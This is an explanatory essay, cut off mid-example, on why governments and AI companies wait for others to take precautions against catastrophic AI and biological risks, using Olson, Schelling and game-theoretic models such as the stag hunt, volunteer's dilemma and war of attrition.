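# Why governments and AI companies wait for others to act first on catastrophic risks, and whether small early agreements help

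## A shared danger and a cost that falls on whoever acts first

Some dangers threaten many countries and companies at once, and a precaution taken by one also protects the others. An epidemic that began with a laboratory-made virus would spread across borders. If a company lost control of an AI system, the damage would not be limited to its customers. Governments and companies often agree that such a danger exists, and roughly on what would reduce it, but still wait for someone else to act first.

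On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, disclosed that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay makes the model safer, people everywhere gain a little, including the staff and shareholders of Anthropic's competitors, but only Anthropic loses the six weeks.

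A company that makes DNA to order faces a similar choice. Before filling an order, it can check whether the genetic sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer is who they claim to be. This screening takes staff and software, slows delivery, and will sometimes turn away an honest biologist. The company bears these burdens, while everyone benefits from the lower chance that someone assembles a pathogen from mail-order DNA. If a customer it refuses then buys from a competitor that doesn't screen, the company has lost the sale and the world is almost no safer.

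A government faces the third decision when a rival is building a powerful technology, such as an AI system that finds and exploits flaws in other people's software. If the government limits its own work on such systems, it lowers the risk that one of them escapes or sets off a crisis by accident. That makes people safer in the rival country and in countries that have no such program. But the government is then at a disadvantage in espionage and war, and its own citizens may suffer as a result.

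### The basic terms

Lower pandemic risk is a **public good**, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they helped provide it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) more precisely defines a good as public for a group if, once any member has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the rest. He points out that one country's military spending can be a public good for its own citizens and a "public bad" for its neighbour's. The same may be true of a lead in AI that a government describes as a safety measure.

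**Free riding** means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. When most DNA suppliers screen, one that never does is free riding on their caution. The same incentive can do harm even when nobody is free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes the case in which some contribute and others benefit without contributing from the case in which nobody contributes, so there is nothing to free ride on. Much of the waiting over AI looks like the second case.

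Both are examples of a **collective-action problem**, a situation in which each actor's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than joint action would. It differs from a coordination problem, which information alone can solve. If two friends fail to meet because each went to a different cathedral, they only need to know where to go, since both already want to meet. In a collective-action problem, everyone can know what the others are doing and what would be best for all, and still have a reason to do something else.

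The last term, **first-mover cost**, means what an actor loses by taking a precaution before its rivals do, such as delaying, testing or limiting a product. It differs from the "first-mover advantage" of business books, which is the profit a firm makes by reaching a market before its competitors. The two are connected, because a company that delays a model may give a competitor that advantage.

First-mover cost is also narrower than the cost of the precaution, because it includes only the losses that would vanish if everyone took the precaution. A DNA supplier pays for its screening software whatever its competitors do, but it loses customers only to competitors that don't screen. An agreement that all suppliers will screen can prevent those lost sales, but each supplier still has to pay for the software.

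### Why a shared interest does not produce action

Olson argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and want the same result. Every farmer might gain from a tariff, for example, and the farmers might still not organise to get one. Many economists and political scientists before Olson had assumed that groups act on their common interests much as one person acts on his own.

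Olson began with a competitive market. All the firms in an industry would benefit if they cut production and the price rose. But a small firm that cuts its own output sells less and has no detectable effect on the price. So each firm keeps producing, the price falls, and together they earn less than they could have. Olson argued that lobbying has the same structure. He later restated the argument for economists in *collective action* (Olson, 2008), using the example of a farmer deciding whether to pay dues to an organisation that campaigns for a tariff. If the tariff passes, the farmer gets the higher price whether he paid or not, and his dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. He and his neighbours therefore keep their money, and the campaign goes unfunded.

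Suppose a precaution costs the actor who takes it 20 and yields benefits worth 100, shared equally among ten actors. An actor who takes it alone pays 20, receives 10, and ends up 10 worse off. If all ten take it, each pays 20, receives 100, and ends up 80 better off. All ten would prefer the second outcome, but none has a reason to act first.

Olson says the result holds even when everyone in the group agrees about the common good and how to reach it. His best evidence is the national state. A state can appeal to patriotism, and often to a shared religion or ideology, and it provides law and order, which everyone needs. Yet he observes that no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, and all of them levy taxes.

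The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The name is unfair to him, because he allowed two exceptions. The first is a selective incentive, his term for a reward that only contributors receive or a penalty that only non-contributors face. Examples are a tax and a union rule that only members may hold a job. The second is a small group. If only two actors share the benefit of 100 in the example above, each gains 50 from its own precaution, more than the 20 it costs, so each will act without waiting for the other. Members of a small group also notice what the others do, so they can bargain. David Hume made this point in 1739, writing that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

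This makes it harder to apply Olson's argument directly to frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and two governments matter far more than the rest. On Olson's account, such a small group should do better than a nation's farmers. He did warn that small groups usually stop short of the best outcome for all, and that their largest member tends to carry more than its share. His account therefore predicts too little caution, unevenly spread, but it doesn't quite explain why a company with a great deal to lose from a catastrophe would fear acting first. Explaining that fear requires a case in which the actors are competing with each other.

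### Hockey players without helmets

The economist Thomas Schelling described such a case in hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with the brain injury Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered when a stick hit him, and with a 1969 *Newsweek* explanation of why players still would not wear helmets. The star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Others feared that opponents would laugh at them, and many believed that a helmet would make them play worse. One player admitted that going without was foolish but said he did it "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey was so shaken by seeing the injury that he vowed to wear a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that he did not.

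A column in the Taipei Times (2005) sets out the mechanism. A player who leaves his helmet off perhaps sees and hears a little better, or frightens opponents a little more, and so his team's chances improve. He also runs a greater risk of injury, which he accepts if he cares enough about winning. Then the opponents take theirs off as well. The teams' chances return to where they were, and everyone on the ice now carries the extra risk for nothing. The trouble comes from the fact that hockey rewards players for being better than somebody else. Where people earn their reward by absolute performance, one man's choice to protect himself costs him nothing in relation to others. (The columnist adds that players almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots. He cites no particular vote, and the player in *Newsweek* is the better witness.)

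Schelling's helmet example differs from Olson's argument, though the two are often treated as the same. A helmet protects the player who wears it, so it is not a public good, and the players had every private reason to want one. They still went without because wearing one would have put them at a disadvantage against opponents, which mattered more to them. So the AI company and the DNA supplier face two separate obstacles. Most of the benefit of their caution goes to others, as Olson described, and being cautious means losing ground to a rival, as with Schelling's players.

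A helmet protects a player even if nobody else wears one, but if one AI laboratory stops and the others carry on, one of them may still build the dangerous system at about the same time. According to a Fudan University summary of one proposal for a pause in AI development, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors, technically and commercially, without achieving the safety it stopped for.

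Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can also gain by acting first. In the "Race to the Top" he describes, a company that behaves responsibly attracts the best recruits, and its competitors copy the practice to win them back. He reports that this has happened repeatedly, and it may well have, but his evidence is his own recollection. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead. The gain in reputation may outweigh the loss for some precautions, but the first-mover problem remains for the rest.

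### Firms cite firms, governments cite governments

The helmet problem was easy to solve in principle, because a league has authority over all the teams and can make helmets mandatory for everyone on the same day. A national government can likewise bind all the companies on its territory at once, but no one has that authority over governments.

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, described a collective-action problem at two levels in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, written for The Indian Express after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026. Companies say they cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries give the same reason for not restraining themselves. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, changed its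 safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Among governments, Reddy points to the American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which Washington imposed to keep its lead, and to the Trump administration's resistance to calls for a slowdown.

Competition between firms and competition between countries reinforce each other. A government could solve the problem among its own firms by binding all of them at once. But it would be doing so without any promise that other countries would follow, so it hesitates for the same reason its firms did. The firms then cite foreign rivals as well as domestic ones. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, and that they compete with the blessing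 of a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. Amodei asks for a slower pace but also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Amodei's own plan follows the same division. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that came before the delay, proposed three steps. Anthropic committed immediately to the first, which was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The second, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, would need the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries. Some forms of coordination would also need help from governments, since the law might otherwise prevent them. The third step needs agreement between rival states. Anthropic was ready to take alone only the step that put it at the least disadvantage against its competitors, which is what the theory would lead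 us to expect even of a company that means what it says.

### Delay without ignorance or bad faith

An institution may delay acting on a danger even when it understands the danger and cares about it. People tend to assume that inaction comes from ignorance or indifference, and sometimes they are right.

The large AI companies can hardly claim to be unaware of the danger. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) reports that the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every risk their lawyers can think of in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, but it does show that the company had considered one. The companies also knew each other's views. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories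 endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. This was close to the unanimous agreement that Olson had said would not be enough.

The Chinese newspaper Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) dismissed the September appeals as an attempt to keep hold of the market, noting that the same companies were expanding their computing power and preparing new models. The observation is fair, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincere company that feared its rivals would have done the same. A better test is how a company responds when offered a rule that would bind everyone. Amodei's November essay does call for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Even that is not decisive, since an established leader may favour rules that it can afford and smaller competitors cannot.

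A company can face a real collective-action problem and also use it as an excuse. A company with no intention of stopping would also say "We would stop if the others did", and outsiders often cannot tell the difference. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's six weeks, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original starting date or will see the new one.

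Still, the right remedy depends on why governments and companies fail to act. If they don't understand the danger, they need better information, and if they are acting in bad faith, they need new leadership or penalties. But if well-informed people of good will are waiting for each other, more warnings will achieve little, and their replacements will be in the same position. The remedy then has to change what each government or company can expect to happen if it acts.

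Why do governments and companies that see a common danger keep waiting for each other to act, even as AI and biotechnology make waiting more dangerous? And can a small, narrow agreement, such as a hotline between two capitals or screening of DNA orders, reduce the disadvantage of acting first enough that the other side joins?

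## Four games that explain why each actor waits

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and they have found several reasons for waiting. A game consists of players, the choices open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers showing how much each player values each outcome. A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, though the outcome may still be bad for everyone.

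### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two governments are building powerful AI systems. Without knowing the other's choice, each must decide whether to restrain its program or race. The table gives one government's payoffs in two games, and its rival has the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

| This government | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| restrains | restrains | 4 | 4 |
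| restrains | races | 0 | 0 |
| races | restrains | 5 | 3 |
| races | races | 2 | 2 |

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the government gets 5 points by racing and 4 by holding back, and if the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

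The **stag hunt** changes only the payoff for racing alone, from 5 to 3, perhaps because a government that rushes ahead with an unsafe system is itself exposed to an accident. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, and racing is still the best reply to racing, so the game has two equilibria. In the parable by Rousseau that gives the game its name, hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag while the others chase rabbits gets nothing.

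In a stag hunt, a government's best choice depends on the probability, q, that it assigns to its rival restraining itself. Restraint yields 4q on average and racing yields 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so restraint is better when q is above two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will therefore race, even though it would prefer joint restraint and thinks the rival probably would too. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* contains a stag hunt with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone, which lowers the threshold to one half.

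In a stag hunt, a government with proof that its rival was holding back would hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the same proof wouldn't lead it to hold back, because it could get 5 by going ahead while its rival held back.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Some precautions need only one actor. If several companies notice a dangerous flaw in software they all use, a single report to its maker is enough, but whoever reports it has to spend staff time and perhaps admit to an embarrassing breach. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled such cases as the **volunteer's dilemma** (*Volunteer's Dilemma*, 1985). In this game, every player benefits if at least one volunteers, only volunteers give something up, and everybody loses if nobody volunteers.

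In this game, an actor does best to volunteer if nobody else will and to hold back if somebody else will. For each actor, there is an equilibrium in which that actor alone volunteers, and everyone prefers the equilibria in which somebody else does. If the actors are all alike and can't talk, they have no way to settle on one of these, which leaves an equilibrium in which each volunteers with the same probability.

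That probability comes from comparing what an actor gets by volunteering with what it gets by holding back. If the benefit is b, the cost is c and there are n actors, a volunteer gets b − c for certain. An actor who holds back gets b, unless all n − 1 others also hold back, in which case it gets nothing. The two choices must be equally good, since otherwise everyone would take the better one. They are equally good when the chance that all the others hold back is c/b. Each actor therefore holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

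If volunteering has a cost equal to a fifth of the benefit, each of two actors volunteers 80% of the time, and nobody acts in 4% of cases. With five actors, each volunteers 33% of the time, and nobody acts in 13% of cases. With ten, each volunteers 16% of the time, and nobody acts in 17% of cases. Adding possible volunteers makes the group less reliable, even though one volunteer is always enough. Diekmann connected this result with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described in 1968.

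The actors gain nothing on average from their chance to free ride, because the risk that nobody acts cancels out what they save by not volunteering. If each gains 100 when anyone volunteers and loses 20 by volunteering itself, each expects 80, the same as if it volunteered every time.

Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can talk freely and so choose a volunteer. Sharing the burden can also help. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the burden of volunteering falls steeply as more actors step forward, and if that burden is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to act than a smaller one.

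### The war of attrition

Diekmann's actors choose only once, but a government that does nothing in March can still act in April. Game theorists call the timed version a **war of attrition**. Everyone loses something while they wait, and the first to give in bears the burden of ending the wait. Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff applied it to public goods in *Dragon-Slaying and Ballroom Dancing* (1984).

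In the simplest case, all n actors would lose the same amount c by acting and know it, and each loses d for every month in which nobody acts. An actor that waits loses d a month, but avoids losing c if somebody else acts first. If each actor acts at a rate of r per month, the other n − 1 act at a combined rate of (n − 1)r, so waiting saves an actor (n − 1)rc a month on average. In equilibrium this saving equals d, so r is d/((n − 1)c). All n actors together act at a rate of nr, and the average delay is one divided by that rate, or **(n − 1)c/(nd)**.

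Suppose that acting is as bad for an actor as waiting 12 months. A pair would then wait 6 months on average before someone acts, and a group of ten would wait 10.8 months. Some waits would be much longer, with about 2% of pairs and 11% of groups of ten still waiting after two years.

Delay also greatly increases the group's total losses. If one of the ten had acted on the first day, the group's total loss would have equaled 12 months of one actor's losses. Waiting adds 10.8 months of losses for each of the ten, or 108 in all, which brings the total to 120.

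If costs differ and each actor knows only its own, an actor with a high cost holds out longer because it has more to gain if another actor gives in. The actor with the lowest cost gives in first. The average delay follows the same formula, with c replaced by the expected value of the lowest cost in the group. The table shows the average delay in months when costs, measured in months of loss, are equally likely to fall anywhere within a range.

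| Number of actors | All costs are 12 | Costs between 10 and 14 | Costs between 0 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

When the burden of acting varies widely between members, a large group acts sooner than a small one because it is more likely to include someone for whom acting is easy. When the burden varies little, the large group is still slower. The few frontier AI companies probably belong in the middle column for any precaution that would slow them all by a similar amount. For a precaution such as publishing a safety test, some company may well have done most of the work already.

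Private information also gives each actor a reason to exaggerate how much acting would hurt it. If the others believe that acting would ruin it, they will stop waiting for it and act themselves. Since everyone knows this, the others mostly discount such claims, and an actor has to prove them by waiting.

### Whether one, many or all must act

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that some public goods are harder to provide than others because of how individual contributions combine. For a **best-shot** good, only the largest contribution counts. His example was a ring of missile batteries around a city, where one hit on the incoming missile saves everyone. For a **summation** good, the contributions add up. For a **weakest-link** good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. For example, if each citizen of a low-lying island maintains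 a stretch of the sea wall, the flood comes in at the lowest point.

The first warning of an outbreak is a best-shot good, and so is a method of detecting deception in AI systems if its inventor publishes it. Best-shot goods lead to the volunteer's dilemma, or to the war of attrition if the actors can wait.

Summation goods usually lead to a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The ten actors in the earlier example, who each lost 10 by taking the precaution, faced one. General safety research and monitoring sewage for new viruses are roughly summation goods, because every extra contribution helps a little.

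Weakest-link goods lead to a stag hunt. The ten actors still face a cost of 20, but each receives 100 only if all ten take the precaution, and nothing otherwise. An actor that expects the other nine to take it gains 100 by paying 20, and no longer wants to free ride because it would lose the 100 too. But an actor that expects one of the others to fail will keep its 20.

Storing dangerous pathogens safely comes close to this, since one careless laboratory can start an epidemic. So does screening DNA orders when a refused customer can easily find a supplier that doesn't screen. Neither is a pure case. For example, screening by most suppliers still stops an attacker who is lazy or badly informed.

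Large groups have particular trouble with weakest-link goods. In the two-player stag hunt above, a government needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. If there are ten players with the same payoffs, and one defector is enough to spoil restraint for the rest, each player needs to be two-thirds sure that all nine others will hold back. If those nine decide independently, the player must be about 96% sure of each one.

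One danger can involve all three kinds of good. A single laboratory can invent a safety technique for everyone, but keeping a dangerous AI system from being built requires restraint from everyone able to build it. This restraint is a stag hunt only if the danger outweighs the prize for racing alone. If the prize is large enough, an actor will be tempted to race because all the others have stopped.

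### Volunteers in the laboratory

Economists have tested the timed games in experiments. *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon* (Otsubo and Rapoport, 2008) reports one in which each member of a group could volunteer at any of a fixed number of steps. The volunteer received less than the others, and everyone's payoff shrank with each step that passed. All the participants knew these rules and faced the same payoffs, and the experimenters paid them according to how well they did.

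On average, the subjects volunteered earlier than the theory predicted, and more readily when the cost was low. But they mostly failed to reach any of the efficient solutions, in which exactly one person volunteers immediately and the rest do nothing. They also differed a good deal in how willing they were to free ride, even though their incentives were identical.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) measured this variety directly in *Let Me, or Let George?*. They put subjects into groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one unlucky member a $10 bonus. Any of the others could give up $1 in some sessions, or $4 in others, and the unlucky member would then receive $9 or $6, the same as the giver had left. Before a 30-second clock started, they could tick a box to volunteer at the first possible instant. Once it was running, they could volunteer immediately, at the last moment or not at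 all. Only the first volunteer paid, and nobody learned during the round whether someone else had volunteered. Each subject played thirteen rounds in changing groups.

Between 15% and 36% of subjects, depending on the session, volunteered immediately. These people evidently wanted to do the good deed themselves, since anyone who only wanted it done would have waited to see if someone else would pay. When the experimenters named the donor to the whole room afterwards, 36% volunteered immediately at a cost of $1 and 19% at a cost of $4. Without public recognition, the shares were 22% and 15%, a difference small enough to be chance.

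Some subjects refused to help even when nobody else could. About a fifth refused when helping cost $1, and about two-fifths refused when it cost $4.

For a best-shot good, a few eager people are enough. If 15% of people would act immediately, a group of seven possible donors has a 68% chance of containing at least one of them, compared with 28% for a group of two. Bergstrom and colleagues think such people explain the success of Wikipedia and bone marrow registries, which standard theory doesn't predict. They add that a few eager people are not enough when nearly everyone must take part. If 20% of people refuse, a group of ten has only about a 10% chance of containing no refusers.

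Companies and governments have less reason to be generous than these subjects did, because the beneficiary is often a rival. Lin and Wang (2013), in *Other-regarding Preferences in Experimental Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas*, paired people with either another person or a computer and had them decide when to volunteer for both members of the pair. Subjects were more willing to volunteer when their partner was a computer. Lin and Wang concluded that envy made subjects reluctant to volunteer when another person would gain. Those subjects were strangers playing for small sums, and the effect is probably no weaker between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between Washington and Beijing.

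### Which game is the AI race?

Politicians and company executives often talk about the contest between the United States and China as if it were a prisoner's dilemma, in which America has to race because China will. Scholars disagree about whether it is one.

RAND, the American research organisation where Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, has published several models of the contest. The most explicit is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each develop AGI at either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. A country that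 keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c from misuse, loss of control or war.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. So the report's answer is conditional, despite its title.

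Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating a racing one. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the expected loss from the added risk of catastrophe is 10, both countries race. If it is 30, each should hold back if it is more than 80% sure the other will too, because the required confidence in this model is the gain divided by the loss. If the loss is 48, 50% confidence is enough. Holding back can make sense only when the expected loss is above 24. A government that put the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000, ten times the value of coming first, would reach that line if it thought racing added just 2.4 percentage points to the risk.

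The model assumes that the expected loss c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that joins a race already under way adds no danger. This is why racing is always the best reply to racing. If a second racer added more than 24 to the expected loss, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the game. They also assume that both countries have the same information and assess the risks in the same way.

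A more pessimistic RAND model followed in June 2026, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026). It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the conflict worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes the accumulating risk of catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues build their model differently, but they also find that fear of a shared disaster can make restraint possible.

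Root treats sabotage as a response to competition, but others have proposed it as a remedy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face preventive sabotage by its rivals, and that this threat could deter the bid, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. A RAND researcher disagrees, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, sabotage is too weak to stop a race, and Root's starting point is also less plausible.

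Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI, rather than racing, is rational for each state. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational for a state only if it expects others to show restraint too.

The philosophers Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that the contest resembles a stag hunt because AI differs from the prize in a race. In a race, they say, only one player can enjoy the prize, and neither can keep it from the other. A company can keep people from using its AI models, but one person's use of a model doesn't prevent another's. OpenAI could shut Chinese users out of its models, for example, but anybody can run the Chinese company DeepSeek's models on their own machines.

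This argument is weaker than their conclusion. Two countries can use the same model, but they can't both be ahead, and being ahead is what advocates of racing want. Babic and Wong also define the stag as trade and the prevention of dangerous misunderstandings, which two countries could pursue while both developed AI at full speed. So the contest could easily be a stag hunt over crisis communication and a prisoner's dilemma over the pace of development.

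Much of the disagreement is about what the winner would gain. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads in AI "wins". If that means lasting dominance, A is far above B and racing is tempting even at considerable risk. But the political scientist James Fearon contends in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear powers will still be able to destroy each other after AGI. If he is right, a country that came second could still deter the winner, and the prize would be smaller.

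A contributor to Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race between the two countries is, because they could reach powerful AI at about the same time and keep the balance between them. But in a close race, a short burst of speed is also more likely to decide the winner, which lowers x in Abraham and colleagues' model and increases the temptation to cheat on the truce.

People also disagree about whether racing makes a catastrophe more likely. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage warns that fast development leads companies to cut corners. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is that governments will miscalculate during a long period when nobody knows how close AGI is. Faster development could therefore make the world more stable. If she is right, c is small or even negative, and the case for restraint largely disappears.

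The two countries seem to judge this danger differently. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that American technology leaders think AI may soon improve itself beyond human control, while Chinese companies, which have less computing power, believe this is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree with the companies and worry more about political and social risks. Chan asks why China would accept a slowdown to prevent a crisis it doesn't expect soon.

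Expecting AGI later can also favour restraint. When Abraham and colleagues let their game continue over many rounds until AGI arrives, each country can threaten to abandon restraint if the other cheats. If AGI is distant enough, this threat can sustain restraint, provided both countries do better in the meantime by developing AI cautiously together than by racing. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon find that the threat weakens as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to carry it out. Root, by contrast, finds that repeated play makes matters worse, so the effect of repetition depends on what the players can do to each other in each round.

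Some American officials doubt they could ever know what China was doing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Fox News that the United States could neither trust China nor check its compliance, so a slowdown would "hand the whole ball game to China". If the two countries are in a stag hunt, this is a reason to look for better ways of checking, because they lack only confidence in each other. But Sacks also assumes that China would race if it could do so unseen, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

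The two governments may be playing different games. Suppose Washington has the payoffs of a stag hunt and Beijing has those of a prisoner's dilemma, or the reverse. The government in the prisoner's dilemma will race whatever the other does, and the other, knowing this, will race too. Both will also race if both are in a stag hunt but one wrongly believes that the other is not.

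## What the first mover pays

Whether two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much one gains by pressing ahead while the other holds back. The one that holds back suffers a corresponding loss, which has several parts.

A company that tests a model for another month loses time to competitors that keep training theirs. It can then lose customers, because a business that builds its software around a competitor's model has to rewrite and retest that software before it can switch back. Researchers who want to work on the most capable system have a reason to leave for the company building it, though Amodei reports that caution has also attracted recruits. Investors may be slower to put in more money if the revenue they expected arrives late. These losses compound, because a company with fewer customers can afford fewer chips and then trains its next model more slowly.

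A company that stops first pays for its idle data centre whether or not its competitors stop too, so the cost of moving first is only what it loses to those competitors.

A government usually worries most about losing its military or economic lead. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, they agreed to set up a system to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump also said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A limit on training could greatly reduce a country's lead, which an alert system would barely affect.

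A government that regulates alone may also drive industry abroad. If one country taxes emissions, steelmaking shifts to countries that don't, which climate economists call carbon leakage. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, distinguish leakage from two other ways countries respond when others cut emissions. They may free ride on those cuts, or their incomes may change, which changes how much environmental protection they want. Leakage and free riding raise emissions elsewhere, but a country that grows richer may choose to pollute less. An AI start-up could also move abroad, though a company tied to several giant data centres would find it harder.

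Finally, a government that acts first can lose leverage. Washington could offer to ease its controls on chip exports in return for Chinese limits on AI training. If it eased them first, as a gesture, it would have less to offer when talks began.

### Spending a lead

A developer's **lead** is the time a rival would need to match its present capability. If a developer with a three-month lead spends two months on extra safety work while its rival carries on, the lead shrinks to one month. Spending four months would put the developer one month behind.

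For a developer with a three-month lead, a precautionary delay of up to three months only reduces that lead, but a few more days would lose it first place. If most of the benefit goes to whoever is first, most of the loss from being cautious comes when the developer falls behind.

Developers rarely know exactly how far ahead they are. A developer that thinks its lead is equally likely to be anywhere from one to five months has a 75% chance of staying first if it spends two months on safety, and a 25% chance if it spends four. Amodei says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so the six weeks Anthropic gave up in November 2026 could have been half of its lead or all of it.

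If the rival also spends two months on safety, the leader can spend four and still finish a month ahead. Each month the rival spends on safety lets the leader spend one more and finish just as far ahead.

### When one does more and the others do less

The rival in that example either carried on or joined in, but it might instead do less because the first mover has done more. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) studies a country that cuts its emissions further than its own interest requires, perhaps to set a good example. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) sets out the reasoning.

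Every country benefits from the total of all cuts but pays only for its own. Each additional unit of total cuts is worth a little less than the last, and each additional unit of a country's own cuts costs a little more. A country acting in its own interest keeps cutting until the next unit would cost it more than it gains. If its neighbour cuts more, the next unit is worth less, so the country cuts less.

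In a simple model, two identical countries cut air pollution. When their combined cuts have reached Q units, one more unit is worth 12 − Q to each country, and a country that has already cut q units faces a cost of q for its next one. Each country then does best to cut 6 units minus half of whatever the other cuts, so in equilibrium each cuts 4 and the total is 8. If the first country sets an example by cutting 6, the second cuts only 3, so the first country's two extra units raise the total by just one, to 9.

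The first country ends up 6.5 points worse off than in the equilibrium, and the second 7 points better off. If the second had kept cutting 4, the first would have lost only 4 points. It lost the other 2.5 because the second country reacted.

In this game, the neighbour never cancels all of the extra effort. But Hoel found that total emissions can rise if the countries go on to negotiate a treaty, because the neighbour already has much of what it wanted and will give less for the rest. He concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for an environmental group to press its own government into unilateral cuts.

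In *Sequential Contributions to Public-Goods*, Varian (1994) found that people who contribute in turn, each seeing what the others have already given, provide less in total than people who contribute at the same time, or at best the same amount.

An example in his earlier working paper, *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990), shows why. Put into round numbers, the example is that Anna and Ben both want a public good. If each were the only contributor, Anna would pay for 100 units and Ben would pay for 60.

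1. Suppose they decide at the same moment. Ben knows that Anna wants 100 units and will make up any shortfall, so he gives nothing and she gives 100.
2. Anna would like to threaten to give nothing, so that Ben has to pay. He has no reason to believe her, because if he gave 60 she would want to add the other 40.
3. Now suppose Anna goes first and can't add anything later. She gives nothing. Ben sees that no more is coming and gives 60.

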